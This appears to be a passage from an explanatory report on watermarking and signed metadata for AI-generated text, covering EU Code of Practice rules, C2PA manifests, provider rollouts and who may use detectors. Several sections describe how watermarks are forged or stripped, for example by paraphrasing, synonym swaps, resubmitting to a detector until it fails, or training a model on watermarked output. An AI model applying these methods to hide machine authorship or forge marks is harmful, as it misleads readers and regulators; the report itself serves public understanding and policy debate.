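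Several groups are trying to put the watermark in a text's meaning so that it survives rewording. *AliMark* (2026) marks whole sentences, and *SemField* (2026) also uses a semantic signal. The 2025 study of SynthID-Text proposes a hybrid that puts signals in both the wording and the meaning. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, meaning-based watermarks can survive paraphrasing, but generating the text takes more computing. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral use watermarks that work token by token. Li Xiang, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that meaning-based watermarks are one of the two main directions for future work, and that both still face considerable technical problems.

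### Can someone forge a watermark?

Forging a watermark means making text carry a provider's mark when the provider's model did not write it. A forged mark could get a student or journalist accused of using AI for work they wrote themselves. It could also make the provider appear responsible for abusive or false text. Once people know that forgery is possible, anyone whose text carries a genuine watermark can claim that someone planted it.

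Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that forging the green-list watermarks of the time was practical. An attacker could study a model's output and learn enough about the hidden rules to write new text with the mark, or to remove the mark from existing text more effectively. The attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, including against methods that researchers had considered safe. Staab said in MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) that even the most advanced watermarks did not meet regulators' requirements.

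The same group at ETH Zürich later tested SynthID-Text and this time found the watermark easy to remove but much harder to forge. The finding matters for Claude as well as Gemini, because Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. A detector for such a watermark will miss many edited texts, but a positive result is less likely to come from forgery.

Making a watermark harder to remove often makes it easier to forge. The simplest green-list method uses one fixed list for every position, so changing a word affects only that word, and 75% of the signal survives when an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens. But a fixed list is also the easiest to learn, because every text reveals more of the same list. A longer window creates far more lists for a forger to work out, but it also makes the signal easier to break. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites Pang and colleagues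 for the view that watermarks that withstand editing are inherently open to forgery.

Forgery methods have also improved since 2024. *DITTO* (2025) shows that a forger can train a second model on a watermarked model's output, so that the second model's text carries the same watermark. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports strong results even against a fixed-list watermark where that approach had worked poorly. Much of this evidence concerns green lists, which none of the four large providers uses, so it doesn't show that anyone can forge the watermark in ChatGPT or Claude.

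A person can also misuse a genuine watermark without learning anything about the key. Inserting the word "not" into a 400-token passage reverses the meaning of a sentence but, with a four-token window, disturbs only about five positions, so the detector will almost certainly still find the mark. *DualGuard* (2025) examined larger changes, in which language models rewrote watermarked texts to include harmful content. A score for harmful content rose from 32 to 92 for news articles and from 51 to 89 for texts about books, although the rewriting altered the wording about as much as an ordinary paraphrase. Even when a watermark links a text to a model, it therefore cannot show that the model wrote a particular sentence.

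### What the Code of Practice asks

Under Measure 3.3 of the Code, a marking should, where feasible, withstand ordinary operations such as paraphrasing and translation. The law firm PLMJ's summary of the requirement also includes copying, modification and attempts to hide the content's origin. Providers have to assess how well a marking withstands these changes with the same measures they use for reliability, such as error rates.

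By that standard alone, current text watermarks fall well short. A detection rate of 17% after synonym replacement does not count as maintained performance, and paraphrasing usually damages a watermark more than synonym replacement does. But the qualifier "where feasible" probably excuses providers from meeting the standard. Bontcheva and colleagues also allow companies to rely on documented internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist, although the authorities can review those tests. A provider could therefore comply with the Code even if its watermark disappears from most paraphrased texts.

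### Will most people bother to remove it?

Defenders of watermarking reply that it can be useful even if a determined person can evade it. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content remains identifiable. Li Xiang makes a similar case for textGrain, which he sees mainly as a check on people who pass on AI text unedited.

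This is a fair defence of watermarking as a way to catch careless use. If four in five of the 300 machine-written texts in the earlier example arrive unedited and the rest have a quarter of their words replaced, the detector finds about 231 of them, or 77%. That detection rate could be very useful to a platform estimating how much of its content comes from one model.

The defence is less convincing when it assumes that only people with something to hide will weaken the mark. Someone who edits a chatbot's draft into their own style may easily change a quarter of the words, and someone who writes in one language and publishes in another will translate the whole text. Both can weaken the watermark without knowing it exists. People with a reason to hide their use of AI, such as students facing an exam board, are also the most likely to weaken it deliberately. Brookings accepts that watermarks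 will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

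## Can signed metadata fill the gap, and who can check a text?

Unlike text watermarks, signed metadata works on a document of any length, and a reader can check it without a secret key. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group whose records are also called Content Credentials. Anthropic describes such a record as a small signed note in a file's metadata. Camera manufacturers use the same standard to record where a photograph came from.

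A program that follows the standard attaches the record in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, such as which software made it and whether a generative model produced the content.
2. It computes a *hash* of the content, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter.
3. It puts the statements and the hash into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It stores the statements, the claim and the signature together in the file. This package is the *manifest*.

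Software that checks the file computes the hash again. If the result differs from the signed hash, the content has changed since it was signed. The software then tests the signature with the signer's public key, which comes in a certificate naming the signer. A public key can verify signatures but cannot produce them, so publishing it doesn't help forgers. With the text watermarks that companies now use, the detector needs the same secret key that was used to put the pattern into the words, so anyone who obtained that key could forge the watermark.

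### From a signed PDF to an email

Suppose a consultant asks an AI service for a report on flood defences and downloads it as a PDF with signed metadata. Whether the metadata survives depends on what the consultant does next with the report.

| What the consultant does | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| Forwards the PDF as an attachment | It stays valid, because the file is unchanged |
| Corrects a figure in a program that ignores C2PA | The program drops the manifest, or keeps it with a hash that no longer matches |
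| Corrects a figure in a program that supports C2PA | The program can add a new manifest that records the edit and refers to the old one |
| Converts the PDF to another format or takes a screenshot | The new file usually has no manifest |
| Copies two paragraphs into an email | Only the characters reach the email, so the record is gone |

The client who receives the email cannot recover the manifest from the words. If the AI service also watermarked the text, the two paragraphs still carry the watermark, but the client needs the service's detector to find it. Metadata therefore helps most with documents that people share as files, and hardly at all with messages, posts and web forms.

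OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that images can also lose their metadata when people upload and download them, resize them or change their format. OpenAI therefore adds an invisible watermark to images as a backup. A watermark is a much weaker backup for text, because rewording easily damages it.

A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the content is true or that a person wrote it. A validly signed report can contain an invented flood statistic. If the consultant pastes a chatbot's answer into a word processor that signs its documents, the new manifest may correctly name the word processor but omit the chatbot. Readers can also mistake human writing for a machine's, because people use Claude to convert files. A Claude credential on a converted document shows that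 Claude processed the file, even if a person wrote every sentence in it.

A missing record doesn't show whether AI made the content. When OpenAI's public checker finds neither metadata nor a watermark in an image, it reports no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image. A missing record is even less informative for text, which loses its metadata every time someone copies it.

### Can a manifest travel inside plain text?

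The C2PA specification now includes a method for text that isn't in a file. It uses *variation selectors*, invisible Unicode characters that normally tell software which form of a symbol to display. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can turn the whole manifest into invisible characters and attach them to the visible text. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add about 5,000 characters to an email that might have only 500 visible ones.

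Unlike ordinary file metadata, the invisible string can survive copying, but only if the reader's selection includes it and the receiving program keeps unusual characters. Many programs clean or normalise incoming text, and a person can deliberately remove the string without changing any visible words. If someone copies only part of the text and the string comes with it, the hash no longer matches, so the checker reports a change whether the text is an innocent excerpt or a falsified document.

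This makes the method useful for a news agency that wants to prove an article is its own, because the agency has a reason to keep the record intact. It is much less useful for exposing someone who wants to hide that they used a chatbot. The two best-known chatbot companies do not use this method for their text watermarks. Anthropic says its watermark uses no hidden characters, and Rijo reports the same of OpenAI's.

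Even for files, coverage is limited. Anthropic's examples of formats that Claude signs are PNG, JPEG and SVG, all image formats. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* similarly judges Claude's marking overall to be narrower than press reports of a broad transparency milestone implied.

### Which text carries no mark?

For text outside a file, then, identification still depends on watermarks, and companies have made different choices about where to apply them.

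Anthropic applies Claude's watermark worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Users cannot opt out, according to Forbes, as cited by Search Engine Journal. Anthropic said in August that it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region but would keep looking at other approaches. It was then still working on watermarks for its older models. By early December its help page listed 19 models with watermark support, including several launched long before August 2026.

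In October, OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU on all subscription plans, with a rollout over the following weeks. It said that starting regionally, rather than making the watermark a global default, gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Developers anywhere can turn on the watermark for selected models in the API, where it is off by default. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name those models or specify what makes ChatGPT text eligible.

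Because the watermark setting is regional, a hotel review that somebody in Toronto writes with ChatGPT may have no watermark when a traveller in Lisbon reads it. Text from the many apps built on OpenAI's models may also lack one. A European company that sells such an app under its own name will usually be a provider with its own duty to mark text, but a reader cannot see whether the company switched the watermark on.

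| Source of the text | Watermark for users in the EU | Watermark for users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, supported models | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT and Codex | On by default for eligible text | Off by default |
| Apps built on OpenAI's programming interface | Only if the developer switches it on | Only if the developer switches it on |
| Open model, run by a hosting company | The host must mark its output | Up to the host, unless people use the output in the EU |
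| Open model, run on the user's own computer | Only if the user adds it | Only if the user adds it |

The gap in the last row is the hardest to close. When people download an open model, they get the part that calculates the probability of each token. Watermarking happens in the next step, when separate software picks a token. Users control that software, so they can run the model without a watermark. A company that releases an open model can sign the Code of Practice and watermark its own chatbot, but that doesn't affect copies of the model running on other people's computers.

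The Code has about 190 signatories, according to Anthropic. ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to it, and reports that Google already watermarks most of its AI text. Providers that serve the EU must mark their output even if they have not signed, but a small developer with no business in Europe may expect that nobody will enforce the law against it.

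A reader can learn much less from a negative result when some models don't watermark their text. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts of 400 tokens, 300 are machine-written and unedited. If all 300 carry the watermark, only 3% of the texts the detector doesn't flag are machine-written. If half of the 300 come from models with no watermark, the detector misses nearly all of those 150 and 12 of the other 150. The machine-written share of the unflagged texts rises to about 19%, even though the detector recognises the watermark just as well as before.

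### A hundred keys

A reader who finds an unfamiliar text doesn't know which company's detector to try. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, such as DeepSeek, each adding a watermark with its own key to comply with the AI Act. Someone who sees a post on social media would then have to check it with a hundred systems to learn whether that one model wrote it.

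Besides the inconvenience, every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of the hundred detectors wrongly flags 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, a human text has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. To keep that chance at 1%, each detector would have to flag only about one human text in 10,000. In the earlier green-list example, where watermarked texts of 200 tokens contain 125 green ones on average, the detector would have to require at least 127 green tokens. It would then catch about 41% of watermarked texts, compared with 89% if it were the only detector in use and could wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

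The Code requires interoperability by 2 February 2027. A common interface could send one text to many detectors at once, so readers would not have to search for the right one. Running more detectors would still raise the chance of a false positive, so the interface's operator would need to set their thresholds jointly. Privacy is also a concern, because an unpublished manuscript or an exam script might pass through dozens of companies. Sharing the watermark keys instead would keep the text in one place but would enable more people to forge watermarks.

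Progress outside Europe looks slower. In October, 樊 said that the large companies' watermarks were incompatible with one another and that there was no clear timetable for a global standard, which would depend on regulators and on cooperation between competitors.

### Who may use the detectors?

Almost anyone can check signed metadata. Anthropic offers a free checker for Claude's credentials, and other programs that support C2PA can read them too. OpenAI has a public web page for checking images and audio, and a service that lets developers build the same check into their own products.

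Sub-measure 2.1.2 of the Code, however, lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, and both companies have done so. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Approved applicants learn only whether the detector found an OpenAI watermark, and nothing about the user, the prompt or the conversation.

In August Anthropic promised to offer a detection service "soon". By early December it was still only a private preview. Regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can ask for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date. Until it does, a university can apply to test a student's essay, but the student can't apply to run the same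 test.

On 2 December, the day the transition period for older systems ended, the news site EUobserver published Byrne's report on the companies' struggle to let people check texts. Aaronson's disappointment at the lack of effective public tools carries some weight, because he proposed the method from which Claude's watermark derives and has no reason to belittle it.

### Should everyone have access?

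One argument for restricting access to detectors is that they make mistakes. OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". In 2023 it had already withdrawn a public tool for recognising AI text by its style, because the tool was too inaccurate. A teacher who checks a short essay and gets a positive result may not ask how often the detector is wrong.

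Li Xiang, textGrain's first author, gave 樊 a second reason. With unlimited access, someone could keep rewording a text and resubmitting it until the detector no longer found the watermark. According to OpenAI's own figures, the detector misses about a third of 400-token passages after synonyms replace 10% of the words. Only someone with a detector can tell whether a particular edit worked, and they can try five different light edits and keep whichever version passes. If each attempt were independent, at least one would succeed 87% of the time, though the real figure is probably lower because some passages carry a stronger watermark than others. A forger could also use a public detector to check which attempts at imitating the watermark succeed.

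These dangers are real, but keeping the detector private offers only modest protection against watermark removal. Someone who replaces a quarter of the words escapes OpenAI's detector 83% of the time, even without feedback from it, and a chatbot can do the rewording in seconds. Search Engine Journal notes reports of open-source projects that aim to bypass or disrupt the watermarks. A private detector mainly prevents people from removing the watermark with the fewest possible changes.

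Restricting access to watermark detectors doesn't prevent false accusations either. A teacher without one can still use a commercial tool that judges style, or rely on a hunch. A watermark test might help someone accused this way, although a negative result could never clear them completely.

Ball, a technical writer, objects to restriction on different grounds. She uses the term "Machine-Only Transparency" for a disclosure that a detector can read but the person looking at the content cannot. She argues that a company can comply fully with Article 50(2) even if someone who receives marked content in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Her example is an image, and public checkers exist for images. The argument is stronger for text, because the recipient would have to belong to an approved organisation to check it.

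Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), argues that the burden of watermarking falls on people who use the tools properly. Limited access to detectors may add to that burden, because honest users cannot test their own work before an employer or a journal does. CREATe, a university research centre, also objects that SynthID-type watermarks flag both too much and too little, even when nobody tries to defeat them.

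Li suggests that any wider access to the detector should come with limits on who can use it and how often, and with clear rules for interpreting the result. A daily cap of a few checks per person would still let a student or an editor test a document, but would slow down trial and error. The cap would not make the result more reliable, and a determined person could get around it by opening several accounts.

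### Labels in practice in China

China's system avoids the problem of secret detectors because its compulsory labels are either visible to readers or stored in ordinary file metadata. But the metadata has the same problem as the consultant's PDF. 樊 reports that it is easily lost when someone copies a file or converts it to another format. Unlike a text watermark, the metadata label can survive a rewrite of the document's body. It then shows that an AI system once produced the file, but not how much of the current text the system wrote.

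Platform checks work better for images and video than for text for the same reason. A platform can look for the label in an uploaded video's metadata, but users usually type or paste comments into a box, so there is no file to inspect. If a user deletes the visible notice and doesn't declare that the text is AI-generated, the platform can rely only on other traces of AI generation.

A statistical watermark could cover part of this gap, and 樊 sees the two techniques as complementary. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Peking University and elsewhere are working on watermarks for Chinese text, and have tested some in simulations on Chinese models. Li cautions that settings tuned on English cannot be reused unchanged, because Chinese differs in its vocabulary and in how predictable its words are. Before applying textGrain to Chinese, engineers would have to recalibrate it, including its limit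 on how much of the freedom in word choice the watermark may use.
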